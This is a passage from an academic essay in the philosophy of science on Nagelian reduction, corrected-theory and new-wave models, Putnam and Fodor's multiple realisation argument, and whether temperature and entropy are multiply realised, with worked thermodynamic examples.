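Temperature is a more important case, because Nagel built his account around it. Thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures by an ideal engine running between them. If the engine takes in 400 joules of heat at the hotter temperature and gives up 300 joules at the cooler one, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3. Thermodynamics also assumes that this ratio is the same whatever substance the engine uses. Feyerabend argues that the definition and this assumption together imply the second law in its strict form. The kinetic theory allows exceptions to that law, so it contains no quantity that fits the definition. He concludes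 that Nagel's bridge law is false, since nothing in nature has a temperature in the old sense.

Feyerabend agrees with Nagel that redefining "temperature" as molecular energy changes the meaning of the Boyle–Charles law. But he considers the change normal and desirable, and he thinks scientists should stop looking for reduction in Nagel's sense.

The conclusion about temperature is hard to believe. If the strict second law were part of the meaning of "temperature", then the gases in the original experiments had no temperature, and the experimenters discovered a law about nothing. More plausibly, their thermometers measured a real quantity that thermodynamics described almost correctly. The two halves of the objection are also hard to reconcile. Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's only if both men meant the same by "distance", "time" and "acceleration", since otherwise the two theories would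 be about different things. The argument from the falling stone is strong because the meanings of these terms stay fixed in it.

### A corrected theory

Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher of science, proposed a repair in 1967. He kept the strict deduction but changed its conclusion to a corrected version of the reduced theory, which must be strongly analogous to the original. For the stone, the corrected law gives an acceleration that depends on height. Schaffner also wanted the corrected theory to predict more accurately, and to show why the original was wrong and why it still worked so well. Newton's formula shows that Galileo's law was wrong because it left out the distance to the earth's centre, and that it worked for short falls because 2H/R is so small. The omission matters a great deal at the distance of the moon, about sixty earth radii away, where the acceleration is only 1/3,600 of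 its value at the ground.

This model still uses bridge laws, but they connect the reducing theory with the corrected theory, not with the original. Votsis and Schurz point out in a set of slides that meanings therefore need to stay fixed only between those two. Schaffner called bridge laws "reduction functions" and took them to state identities that scientists discover by experience. Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* gives one of Schaffner's examples from optics. The older wave theory described light by a "light vector", and physicists can derive several laws of optics from Maxwell's equations if they identify this vector with the electric force vector of electromagnetic theory.

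Nagel made a similar concession in his 1970 paper, where he held that the old laws need only be good approximations to laws that follow from the reducing theory. He had come close to this view in 1961, when he said that a good reduction should correct the laws it explains. An exact derivation of a law can't also correct it, so this nonformal condition was always in tension with his formal condition that the old laws follow from the new theory.

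Nagel conceded less about meaning. In 1961 he had written that an experimental law has "a life of its own", independent of any theory that might explain it, and in 1970 he still held that the terms scientists use to describe their evidence need not get their meaning from the theories they are testing. This seems right for the Boyle–Charles law, which people can test with a gauge and a thermometer whatever they believe about heat. It would not hold for "impetus", because the meaning of that term depends much more heavily on a theory of what causes motion.

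### The generalised model

Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a version of the account that combines Nagel's and Schaffner's work, known as the generalised Nagel–Schaffner model. A reduction has three steps:

1. Add boundary conditions and auxiliary assumptions to the reducing theory, and derive a special version of its laws for the systems in question.
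2. Use bridge laws to replace terms in this special version with terms of the reduced theory. The result is the corrected theory.
3. Show that each law of the corrected theory is strongly analogous to the corresponding law of the reduced theory.

The auxiliary assumptions must not entail the reduced theory by themselves, since the reducing theory would then be unnecessary. They must also use concepts from the reducing theory. In the gas derivation, the assumption that molecules are perfectly elastic meets both requirements. The bridge laws are factual claims that may state either an identity or a reliable correlation. If scientists can derive only some of the reduced theory's laws, the reduction is partial.

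Neither standard example uses all three steps. Galileo's law needs no bridge law, so the second step is trivial. The third step is trivial for the simple gas law, because the corrected law and the original are the same. Van der Waals' law is a better illustration, since its derivation needs the bridge law for temperature and the result only approximates the Boyle–Charles law. The two laws differ by about 10 per cent for the mole of carbon dioxide squeezed into one litre, but by only about 0.4 per cent when the same gas fills 24.6 litres, at about atmospheric pressure.

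In *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence* (2014), van Basshuysen thinks the generalised model is so close to Nagel's later view, and to a 1974 paper by Schaffner, that it doesn't need a new name. If he is right, much of the criticism of Nagel since 1970 has been about a position Nagel had already given up.

### How strong is a strong analogy?

This model relies on the phrase "strongly analogous" to avoid contradiction. Votsis and Schurz write that the solution's success depends on this notion and that Schaffner is "cagey" about it. The definition in the 2010 paper, which Franklin quotes, offers "approximate equality", "close agreement" and "good approximation" as alternatives. These terms are no more exact, and they mainly suit laws that predict numbers.

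Tešić reports two constraints that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues added. The corrected theory must share all the essential terms of the reduced theory, and it must fit the evidence at least as well. Both are sensible, but they can't be the whole definition, because they don't specify how similar the two theories have to be. For example, an old Aristotelian claim holds that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. Newton's theory implies that near the earth, without air, weight makes no difference to the speed of fall. This law also uses the terms "weight" and "speed", and it is far more accurate, so it meets both constraints. Yet it would be absurd to call it a close relative of the claim it overturns.

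For quantitative laws, we can do better by stating a quantity, a range and a tolerance. If we accept an error of 0.1 per cent in the acceleration, Galileo's law is close enough for falls of up to about 3.2 kilometres. At 0.001 per cent, the limit is about 32 metres. The choice of tolerance depends on our purposes, so Feyerabend was right to find a subjective element in approximation. But once we have chosen, whether the two laws agree to that extent is a matter of fact. The choice needn't be arbitrary either, because a reasonable tolerance is the accuracy with which experimenters had confirmed the old law.

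In *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, Rosaler (2013) counts strong analogy among the problems for Nagel's approach. His own approach, which suits this kind of comparison, looks at two models of the same physical system, each describing how the system's state changes over time. For the stone, the two predicted positions are never more than 2.6 millimetres apart during the fall.

Numerical agreement cannot be enough by itself, however, because impetus and momentum agree perfectly. A useful analogy must also preserve enough of what the old theory asserted about the world, and nobody has an exact measure of that. According to Tešić, the generalised model aims mainly to show that the theories are consistent and to let evidence for either support the other. The second aim provides a rough test of whether an analogy preserves enough. Measurements that supported Galileo's law also support Newton's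 corrected version of it, since the two predict nearly the same results. The observation that a stone falls faster than a feather supported the Aristotelian claim, but it does not support the law that weight makes no difference.

The first aim, consistency, is harder to achieve than the model's defenders allow. Tešić explains that deducing one theory from another is sufficient to establish that they are consistent. But what physicists deduce from Newton's theory is a corrected version of Galileo's law, and Newton's theory still contradicts the original. Physicists can accept this because they no longer believe Galileo's law is exactly true. They do not need two consistent theories if they have one theory and a good approximation to part of it. Van Basshuysen treats coherence as the aim instead. Unlike consistency, coherence comes in degrees, which seems a better match for theories that agree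 only approximately.

Schaffner later allowed partial reductions, in which even the analogy partly fails. The model then fits more of real science, but it is harder to say when a reduction has failed. Franklin would set such criteria aside and ask whether the lower-level theory explains the phenomenon, but that question is hard to separate from whether the analogy is strong. To judge whether Galileo's law is close enough to Newton's, we have to understand why it works for short falls, which is already most of the explanation.

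### An image of the old theory

Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle proposed a more radical change, called "new wave" reduction. In Hooker's 1981 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists construct an analogue of the old theory within the new one, using the new theory's vocabulary and whatever limiting assumptions they need. They derive this analogue, or image, from the new theory, then argue that it resembles the old theory closely enough to justify a claim of reduction.

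For a gas, the image is pV = 2E/3, which contains only mechanical terms and can be derived without any bridge law. We then compare it with pV = kT. Because 2E/3 appears where kT does, we may infer that temperature is a measure of molecular energy. The new-wave account thus reaches as a conclusion the link that Nagel used as a premise. Churchland and Bickle regard this as a great advantage, since scientists can recognise a reduction without first knowing the bridge laws.

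New-wave reductions also vary in how much of the old theory they preserve. In a "smooth" reduction, the image matches the old theory almost perfectly, and we can say that the things the old theory described are real and that the new theory describes them too. In a "bumpy" one, the match is poor or requires false assumptions, and we conclude that the old theory's objects never existed. The standard example is phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, which chemists abandoned when they explained combustion by oxygen. Of Feyerabend's two mechanical examples, Galileo's law is near the smooth end and the impetus theory is much closer to the bumpy end. Churchland was especially interested in bumpy reductions because he thought neuroscience might one day eliminate the beliefs and desires of ordinary psychology.

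Ronald Endicott doubts that the new wave offers a new account of reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that bumpy cases are replacements rather than reductions, and that the account of smooth cases restates Nagel's model in different words. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues share the second complaint. Comparing Hooker's definition with the three steps above shows why. Hooker's image is the special version of the reducing theory's laws that we derive in the first step. He then skips the second step and goes directly to the comparison.

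But that comparison requires us to pair terms. To treat pV = 2E/3 as an image of pV = kT, we must match 2E/3 with kT. To conclude that the gas law is *about* molecules, we must also hold that the two expressions apply to the same feature of the same gas, and that claim is a bridge law. Similarity of form cannot replace it. A weight bobbing on a spring and an electric current oscillating in a circuit can obey equations of exactly the same form, but nobody thinks that electricity reduces to springs. Ulises Moulines raised a similar worry about accounts that define reduction as a relation between mathematical structures, since two structures might match by chance and we would learn nothing about the world from the match.

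The new-wave philosophers are probably right about the order of discovery. Physicists accepted that temperature is proportional to molecular energy partly because the mechanical result matched the gas law so well, rather than establishing the link first and then deriving the law. Nagel can agree, because a statement can be a premise of the finished explanation even if it was the last part anyone came to believe. The new-wave account therefore doesn't easily avoid the multiple realisation objection to bridge laws. If pain or temperature is one thing in one system and something physically different in another, the old term has no single counterpart in the new theory, whether we look for one before the derivation or afterwards.

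## Why did Putnam and Fodor think multiple realisation blocks reduction?

In "Psychological Predicates" (1967), Hilary Putnam argued that pain is probably not a brain state, meaning a physical and chemical state of the brain. Most readers know the paper from its reprint, *The nature of mental states* (1975). Many philosophers thought that calling pain a brain state misused the word "pain", but Putnam disagreed. People can know that they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains, but this doesn't rule the theory out, any more than ignorance of molecules stops temperature from being molecular energy.

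Defenders of the claim that pain is a brain state would have to find a state that occurs in every creature that is in pain and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs would all have to be capable of being in that state. A law of nature would also have to guarantee that the state occurs in any extraterrestrial animal that feels pain.

Octopuses, which are molluscs, are Putnam's hardest case. Carls-Diamante (2022) reports in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* that an octopus has about 500 million neurons, with about three-fifths in its arms and only about a tenth in its brain. Only some 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. A freshly severed arm still pulls away from a needle. Putnam's claim that octopuses "certainly feel pain" is a little strong. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*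 describes an experiment in which octopuses with acid injected into an arm groomed the spot and came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. But the experiment had no comparison group given acid and then salt water instead of the anaesthetic.

Putnam admitted that one physical state might occur in all these animals. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have almost the same structure, so perhaps evolution also arrives everywhere at the same physical basis for pain. He called this an ambitious hypothesis, and it is more ambitious still because the theory covers every psychological state. If hunger has one physical basis in a mammal and another in an octopus, the general theory is false, even if it holds for pain. This part of the argument is easy to overrate, since someone could give up the theory for hunger and keep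 it for pain.

A defender could also define a new "state" that a creature is in whenever it is in either the mammal's state or the octopus's. Putnam said nobody needs to take this seriously and gave no further reason.

Putnam himself proposed that pain is a *functional state*, one defined by its causes and effects. For example, a machine that sells tickets for two coins can work with two states. In the first, a coin produces nothing and moves the machine to the second, where another coin produces a ticket and moves it back. This description fits a machine made of cogs as well as one made of circuits. Putnam thought that a similar but much longer description, with probabilities in place of certainties, would fit every animal that feels pain. The relevant inputs would come from organs that normally signal damage, and the animal would strongly prefer to avoid those inputs. He noted that even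 a body with a soul could fit such a description.

*Multiple realisation* occurs when things share a higher-level property but have it because of different lower-level properties, called its *realisers*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* points out that Putnam's passage about octopuses doesn't mention realisation. His argument there needs only the claim that pain has no single physical correlate, and the talk of realisation comes from his functional theory.

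Putnam thought that if pain is a functional state, we can derive psychological laws from statements about how organisms are organised, together with identifications such as "being in pain is such-and-such a functional state". These identifications serve as Nagel's bridge laws. Putnam rejected a link between pain and brain chemistry, but he did not conclude that psychology is irreducible.

### Fodor's schema

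In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor used the same ideas to make a more general argument, covering every science other than basic physics, including economics and psychology. His subtitle, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's 1958 paper, but the account of reduction he attacks is much closer to Nagel's than to theirs.

Fodor thought that many philosophers believed in reduction because they wanted physics to be general, in the sense that every event that falls under a law of any science is a physical event and so also falls under the laws of physics. Fodor wanted this too, but he denied that it requires the special sciences to reduce to physics. He also disliked the demand for reduction because it implies that the more the special sciences succeed, the more they ought to disappear.

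Suppose that S₁ → S₂ is a law of a special science, which we can read roughly as "S₁ events bring about S₂ events". On the account Fodor attacks, this law reduces to physics if and only if there are physical predicates P₁ and P₂ for which all of the following are laws:

- S₁ ↔ P₁ (a bridge law)
- S₂ ↔ P₂ (a bridge law)
- P₁ → P₂ (a law of physics)

A whole science reduces to physics when all its laws do. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an example from cooking, with chemistry in place of physics. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, and sour things contain hydrogen ions. By the laws of chemistry, the two produce carbon dioxide, which is the gas in the bubbles, so the cook's law follows.

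The derivation uses the first bridge law only from left to right and the second only from right to left, but Fodor requires each law to hold in both directions.

Fodor also has to say what the double arrow means. If it means only that two things always occur together, then the bridge laws are compatible with a form of dualism, on which being in pain is a non-physical event that always accompanies a physical one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason to want more than correlation. The Wiedemann–Franz law relates how well a metal conducts heat to how well it conducts electricity, so we can deduce facts about one from facts about the other, but nobody thinks either theory of conduction reduces to the other. To rule out dualism, Fodor takes S₁ ↔ P₁ to mean that every S₁ event is identical to some P₁ event, and vice versa. It follows that every event the special sciences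 describe is a physical event, which he calls *token physicalism*.

The schema also has a consequence for natural kinds. Fodor ties the natural kinds of a science to the predicates in its laws. He admits that this explains one murky notion with another, and that people who disagree about what counts as a law will also disagree about what counts as a kind.

Suppose that every law of economics reduces to physics in the way the schema describes. Every kind in economics occurs in some economic law, so it must also occur in a bridge law. The physical predicate on the other side of that bridge law occurs in a law of physics, so it names a physical kind. Every economic kind therefore matches a physical kind, and the match is a law of nature. Fodor thought this very unlikely, but he did not claim to have refuted it, because he thought science had to settle the question.

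### What monetary exchanges have in common

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, often shortened to "bad money drives out good". In *The Tale of Gresham's Law*, Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau (2005) explain the mechanism with two silver coins that a government values at a dollar each, although one contains only 90 per cent as much silver as the other. Someone with ninety of the heavier coins can have them melted down and made into a hundred of the lighter ones, so the heavier coins soon disappear from circulation.

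Gresham's law has applied to physically very different kinds of money. When Athens ran short of silver in the fifth century BC and issued copper coins, people stopped spending the silver ones. During the French Revolution, paper notes displaced silver and gold, helped by the threat of execution for anyone who refused to trade the notes at face value. After 1965, Americans kept their old silver quarters and spent the new ones, made of cheaper metal. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, adds the hoarding of gold in Germany in the 1920s, when the government was printing large amounts of paper money.

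Fodor accepts that every monetary exchange is a physical event with a true physical description. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covers them all would have to be a wildly varied *disjunctive predicate*, one of the form "is A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ". Monetary exchanges have interesting things in common, and Gresham's law states one of them, but these are not physical similarities. Fodor says it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if the exchanges also formed a physical kind.

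Economists could object to Fodor's example, Gresham's law. In *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy* (1983), Rolnick and Weber argue that it has no convincing explanation and too many exceptions to be called a law. But Fodor only asks us to suppose that it is true, and says that any true generalisation from a future economics would do instead. His argument does need economics to have some laws, because otherwise there would be none that physics fails to explain.

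Fodor makes two claims about the long disjunctive predicate. He grants that it must exist if token physicalism is true. An immortal physicist could wait until the end of history, list every monetary exchange, and describe each one physically. Fodor's first claim is that the predicate would not name a physical kind, because no law of physics is about things that are either bead-passings or cheque-signings.

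The second claim is that the match between the predicate and monetary exchange would not be a law. A law has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. A physicist who listed every form of money in use in 1900 would have left out electronic transfers, and even a complete list at the end of history would leave out forms that people could have used but never did.

Fodor's second claim depends on his first. We could extend the list to every form of money that the laws of physics allow. The list might then be infinite, but it would match monetary exchange in every physically possible case. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, distinguishes a law from a statement that merely holds in every case the laws of nature allow, and the extended match would be at least the latter. Fodor can still deny that the match is a law, but only because of his first claim, that the list doesn't name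 a kind.

Fodor expected psychology to be like economics. He described the psychobiology departments at many universities as a gamble that psychological kinds would match neurological ones, and cited the physiological psychologist Karl Lashley as having doubted that they would. The same psychological function might depend on different neural structures in different animals, or in one animal at different times. Computers made the difficulty worse, because if a machine can have psychological states, it has them without neurons, and people can build equivalent machines out of almost anything. Fodor joked that nobody had expected the unity of science to be refuted by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written some of the first programs designed to imitate human problem-solving.

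### Sunlight, friction and disjunctive laws

Fodor's replacement for the schema keeps token physicalism and drops the requirement that kinds match. A bridge statement may now have the form

S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

where the right-hand side need not name a kind. It means that every S₁ event is identical to some event of one of the listed physical types. Since Fodor thinks that laws relate only kinds, he calls this a true generalisation and not a law. S₂ has a list of its own, which we can write as Q₁ or Q₂ or … or Qₘ. If the special-science law has no exceptions, then for each P on the first list there is a physical law that leads from it to some Q on the second. Copper coins in Athens lead to hoarding by one physical route and paper notes in Paris by another.

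Someone who wants to save the original schema can combine the physical laws. If P₁ always brings about Q₁, and P₂ always brings about Q₂, it follows that whatever is P₁ or P₂ always brings about Q₁ or Q₂. If this conclusion is a law of physics, the special-science law has a counterpart in physics after all.

Fodor agrees that the conclusion is true but denies that it is a law. Joining two laws with "or" gives a truth, but not always another law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but he does not think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

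Most people will agree that the combined statement about sunlight and friction is not a law. The example doesn't settle the case of money, however, because photosynthesis and friction have nothing to do with each other, while the items on the list for money are all forms of money. Fodor says that nobody is forced to agree with him. But those who count the combined statement as a law can no longer say that the kinds of a science are the kinds that appear in its laws, and they need another account of what a kind is.

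Loewer explains that Fodor thinks "money" can name a kind when the equivalent physical list does not, because kinds belong to particular sciences. The items on the list may share nothing that matters to a physicist but much that matters to an economist. If we describe the items as money, a few examples of bad money driving out good are evidence about the next case. Fodor denies that the same examples are evidence for a generalisation about the physical list, even though the list picks out exactly the same things.

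He also answers the worry that there would be no evidence for token physicalism if kinds didn't match. Suppose neuroscientists find some neural event for every pain, but events of different types in different animals. The neuroscientists could still have good reason to identify each pain with its neural event, provided those events share whatever makes something a pain. If what makes something a pain is its effect on behaviour, the neural events need only share that effect, and neuroscience might explain why they do.

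### Laws with exceptions

Fodor thought his replacement also solved a problem about exceptions. Suppose psychologists accept a law that thirsty people who see a glass of water will drink it. One thirsty person reaches for the glass and has a seizure. Psychologists wouldn't normally give up their law because of this, since the seizure is a matter for physiologists.

The original schema, though, rules out the seizure. If thirst at the sight of water is always P₁, P₁ always leads to P₂, and P₂ is always drinking, then thirsty people who see water always drink. To allow for the seizure, we have to give up one of these three statements. If the physical law has exceptions, the unity of science depends on an unreliable physics. If a bridge law has exceptions, we can no longer say that every case of thirst is identical to a physical event of the right type.

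Disjunctive bridge statements avoid this. The thirst of the person with the seizure is identical to a physical event that leads, by strict physical law, to convulsions and not to any event on the list for drinking. So the psychological law has an exception even though the laws of physics have none.

A defender of Nagel could respond that this argument affects only the exact derivation of the old law, which neither Nagel nor Schaffner still required by 1970. A corrected law about thirst could say when people fail to drink. Fodor's answer is that we could make economics exceptionless by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but we would then have a long list of statements about particular monetary systems and could say nothing about money in general. He prefers general laws with exceptions.

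This answer is weaker the more cases a correction has to treat separately. The two constants in van der Waals' law vary from gas to gas, but it is still a single law about gases. A correction that had to treat wampum, banknotes and cheques separately would be much less useful.

Millikan raises a more basic difficulty. She asks why it is a law that thirst leads to drinking, and not just an accident that it often does, if some realisers of thirst lead to drinking and others don't. She also reports that Fodor changed his explanation in 1991, when he held that special-science laws have exceptions because the lower-level laws behind them are incomplete and hold only when further conditions are met. On this view, as Millikan points out, exceptions have no obvious connection with multiple realisation. A law could have exceptions in the same way even if each of its kinds had only one realiser. The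 exceptions argument therefore gives less support to Fodor's replacement than he claimed in 1974.

### Why there are special sciences at all

Fodor thought we have special sciences for more than practical reasons. If they all reduced to physics, we would study economics and psychology only because particles are too small to see and brains are hidden inside skulls. But even if we could see every neuron, we might find that neuroscience has no single kind that corresponds to what a psychologist means by thirst.

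A predicate is *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. Fodor saw no reason to believe what he described as the classical view, that things of different physical kinds can have no projectible description in common. Any two objects, however different physically, share indefinitely many properties, and there may be laws about some of them. The kinds of the special sciences would then cut across the kinds of physics. Fodor concluded that special sciences exist because of "the way the world is put together", not because of the limits of human knowledge.

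Loewer thinks this conclusion could mean two things. He accepts the first, that economists have their own concepts and evidence and can discover a law without knowing how physics makes it true. But Fodor seems to mean the second, that the laws of economics are laws independently of physics, and that the facts of physics do not settle which generalisations are laws. Loewer reports that Fodor liked to tell a story in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and lets them choose any physics that makes them true. Loewer finds this view very implausible, since the laws of physics already determine how every particle in an economy moves (or how likely each movement is). Fodor himself wrote in 1997 that he did not know why there is anything except physics.

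The argument against matching kinds does not need the stronger view. Even if physics fixes every fact about money, including which economic generalisations are laws, the physical description of money can still be a long disjunction. Fodor expected lower-level sciences to explain the exceptions to higher-level laws, and he said that the real purpose of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to those laws. He therefore did not cut the special sciences off from the rest of science. Todorović and Bregant (2025) suggest otherwise in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds* when they contrast his view with the success of cognitive science, which combines several disciplines.

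### The objection in six steps

We can put Putnam's examples and Fodor's schema together as a single argument:

1. A special science reduces to physics only if a bridge law links each of its kinds to a single physical kind.
2. Many kinds in the special sciences are multiply realised: things of different physical kinds belong to them, or could.
3. If a kind is multiply realised, the only physical predicate that applies to exactly the same things is a disjunction of its realisers.
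4. Such a disjunction does not name a physical kind.
5. So many kinds in the special sciences have no bridge law of the required sort.
6. So the sciences that contain those kinds do not reduce to physics.

Steps 5 and 6 follow from the four premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of them. The second premise is an empirical claim, which Putnam and Fodor supported with a few examples and some guesses about machines and extraterrestrials. The third assumes that the different realisers share no further physical property that would pick out exactly the right things. The similarity between octopus and mammal eyes shows that this can't be taken for granted. Fodor's case for the fourth depends on his view that a science's kinds are those that occur in its laws.

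Whether the argument applies to Nagel depends on the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents Fodor as adopting Nagel's account, but Block thinks Fodor in effect adds the condition that bridge laws must link kinds to kinds. Fodor concedes in a note that he is attacking a stronger version of reductionism than many philosophers of science hold. He suspects that many of the weaker versions have the same basic defect, but says he will not try to prove it.

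## Are temperature and entropy multiply realised?

Temperature is central to Nagel's account of reduction, yet it looks multiply realised. A gas, the radiation in an empty oven and the magnetic atoms in a crystal can all be at 300 K, although only the gas consists of freely moving molecules. If Putnam and Fodor's argument is sound, thermodynamics may be as irreducible as psychology. The argument probably has a false premise if thermodynamics does reduce to statistical mechanics.

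Philosophers have used "multiply realised" for two different facts about temperature. The molecules of a single gas can move in countless ways without changing its temperature, and physically different systems can have the same temperature. Only the second fact resembles Fodor's example of wampum, banknotes and cheques.

### One gas with many microstates

Suppose that a box holds a hundred numbered particles, and we record only how many are in each half. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, gives the formula for counting the arrangements. If n particles are spread over several compartments, with n₁ in one, n₂ in another and so on, the number of arrangements is

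n! / (n₁! × n₂! × …)

where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n, and 0! counts as 1. There is only one arrangement with all hundred particles on the left. For an even split there are 100!/(50! × 50!), or about 10²⁹.

We could describe the even split with the disjunctive predicate "particles 1 to 50 are on the left and the rest on the right, or particles 1 to 49 and 51 are on the left and the rest on the right, or …". At a billion arrangements a second, reading this predicate out would take more than two hundred times the age of the universe. But the phrase "fifty particles on each side" picks out the same arrangements and uses only terms already in mechanics.

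The same is true of the temperature of a gas. Helium atoms fly about singly, so if a container holds N of them, each of mass m, the microstates with total kinetic energy E are those for which

(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²) / 2m = E

where p₁ is the momentum of the first atom, and so on. Infinitely many combinations of momenta satisfy this equation. If we give each atom three dimensions for its momentum, these combinations form the surface of a sphere of radius √(2mE) in a space of 3N dimensions. The "disjunction" of microstates is a region in that space, and a single formula of mechanics defines it.

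The formula also allows microstates in which all the atoms are in one corner. These are a tiny proportion of the total, but they are another reason to restrict the bridge law to gases in equilibrium.

Many-to-one relations of this kind are common in physics. The parts of a machine can move in many ways without shifting its centre of mass, yet the centre of mass is still a mechanical property. Fodor's argument applies only if the realisers have no common description in the reducing theory, and the microstates of a gas at a given temperature do have one.

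A common description of a gas and a crystal is harder to find. The best candidate depends on entropy, which physicists define in several ways.

### Entropy by heating and by counting

In thermodynamics, a body that absorbs a small amount of heat δQ at temperature T gains entropy

dS = δQ / T

provided the heating is reversible. This means that it happens without friction and so slowly that the body stays very close to equilibrium, so that a slight change in conditions would make the process run backwards. Suppose that 600 joules of heat pass from a large body at 300 K to a large body at 200 K. The hotter one loses 600/300 = 2 joules per kelvin of entropy and the colder one gains 600/200 = 3, so the total rises by 1. If the heat flowed the other way and nothing else changed, the total would fall by 1, which the second law forbids.

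Boltzmann's formula for entropy is

S = k ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm and W is the number of microstates compatible with the macrostate. To make W finite, we divide the possible positions and momenta into small equal cells. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and R will stand for the gas-law constant for one mole, 8.314 joules per kelvin. The logarithm makes entropies add up. If one box has W₁ possible microstates and another has W₂, the pair has W₁ × W₂, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

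The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs used probabilities instead:

S = −k Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of a microstate, and the sum Σ is over all microstates. If there are W microstates and each has probability 1/W, Gibbs's formula gives k ln W, the same as Boltzmann's. Unequal probabilities give a lower value. For two microstates, the entropy is 0.69k if they are equally probable, but 0.33k if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

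We can check that calculating the entropy change from heat and by counting microstates gives the same result by letting one mole of an ideal gas double its volume at a constant 300 K. The molecules of an ideal gas take up no space and do not attract each other, so the gas's energy depends only on its temperature.

If the gas slowly pushes out a piston, it does work and has to absorb an equal amount of heat to stay at 300 K. The pressure is RT/V, so the work for a small expansion dV is (RT/V)dV. Adding this up from V to 2V gives RT ln 2, or about 1,729 joules. Dividing this heat by the temperature gives an entropy increase of R ln 2, about 5.76 joules per kelvin.

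Each molecule has twice as many cells for its position as before, and the same range of momenta because the temperature hasn't changed. With N molecules, W becomes 2^N times as large, so the entropy rises by k ln 2^N, which is Nk ln 2. For a mole, Nk equals R, so the increase is again R ln 2. Gibbs's formula also gives R ln 2 if all the available microstates are equally probable before the expansion and again afterwards.

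The gas could also have expanded by rushing into an empty chamber after someone removed a partition. It would then do no work and absorb no heat, but its entropy would still rise by 5.76 joules per kelvin, because entropy depends only on a body's equilibrium state and not on how it got there. The heat formula applies only to reversible processes, so to use it we have to imagine a slow expansion between the same two states.

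The entropy increase for the hundred particles depends slightly on which microstates we count. Doubling the space open to them multiplies the number of arrangements by 2¹⁰⁰, which adds 69.3k to the entropy. Going from all on the left to an exactly even split multiplies it by only 10²⁹, which adds 66.8k. The second figure is smaller because exactly even splits make up only 8 per cent of all the arrangements, though about 96 per cent of them have between 40 and 60 particles on the left. For a mole of gas, the two logarithms differ by about 28 out of 4 × 10²³, so the choice makes no practical difference.

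### Temperature without molecules

te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz (2022), in *Is thermodynamics fundamental?*, point out that the textbook statement "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" is false of many systems. Physicists can define a "kinetic temperature" that makes it true, but this matches the temperature of thermodynamics only in special cases, such as a gas in equilibrium.

Electromagnetic radiation is one exception. The walls of any closed container emit and absorb radiation, and in equilibrium the radiation inside has the same temperature as the walls. Its energy is proportional to VT⁴ and its entropy to VT³. At 300 K, a cubic metre of radiation has about six millionths of a joule of energy, while the atoms in a cubic metre of helium at atmospheric pressure have about 152,000 joules. Heating both to 600 K doubles the energy of the helium, if none escapes, but multiplies the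 energy of the radiation by sixteen. Even if the energy of radiation is all kinetic, the rule for gases would still give the wrong temperature, because the average energy of a photon is about 2.7kT and that of a helium atom is 1.5kT.

Another exception is a set of spins, which we can think of as tiny magnets fixed in a crystal. In a magnetic field, each spin points either with the field or against it, and pointing against it takes an extra energy ε. If n of the N spins point against the field, their energy is nε. The number of ways to choose them is N!/(n!(N − n)!), the same formula that counts the ways to divide particles between two halves of a box. The spins do not move from place to place, so this energy is not kinetic.

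A single equation covers all these cases. If we heat a body reversibly and it does no work, all the heat goes into its energy, so δQ equals the change in energy. The definition of entropy then gives

1/T = ∂S/∂E

where ∂S/∂E is the rate at which entropy rises with energy while the volume, or whatever else we could do work on, stays fixed. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, start from a more general equation of the same kind, in which one variable can stand for the volume of a fluid or for the magnetic moment of a magnet.

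For each system, we can write the entropy as a function of the energy and find the temperature from that function. In the radiation row, a is a constant of nature.

| System | Entropy | 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-like gas | (3/2)Nk ln E + Nk ln V + constant | 3Nk/2E |
| Radiation | (4/3)(aV)^(1/4) E^(3/4) | (aV/E)^(1/4) |
| Spins, with n = E/ε | k ln [N!/(n!(N − n)!)] | (k/ε) ln [(N − n)/n] |

The entropy of the gas is calculated from the surface area of the sphere of possible momenta, which grows almost exactly in proportion to E^(3N/2). Rearranging the last entry in the gas's row gives E = (3/2)NkT, which is Nagel's bridge law. So the law that Nagel added as a separate premise follows from the more general equation and a count of the microstates.

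Electron spins in a field of one tesla, roughly that of a strong permanent magnet, are an example of the bottom row. Their temperature is about 0.6 K if a tenth of them point against the field, and about 1.2 K if a quarter do. If more than half do, adding energy *reduces* the number of possible arrangements, and the temperature is negative, which a mean kinetic energy can't be. Lavis and colleagues note that one standard version of the second law must be modified to allow for such temperatures.

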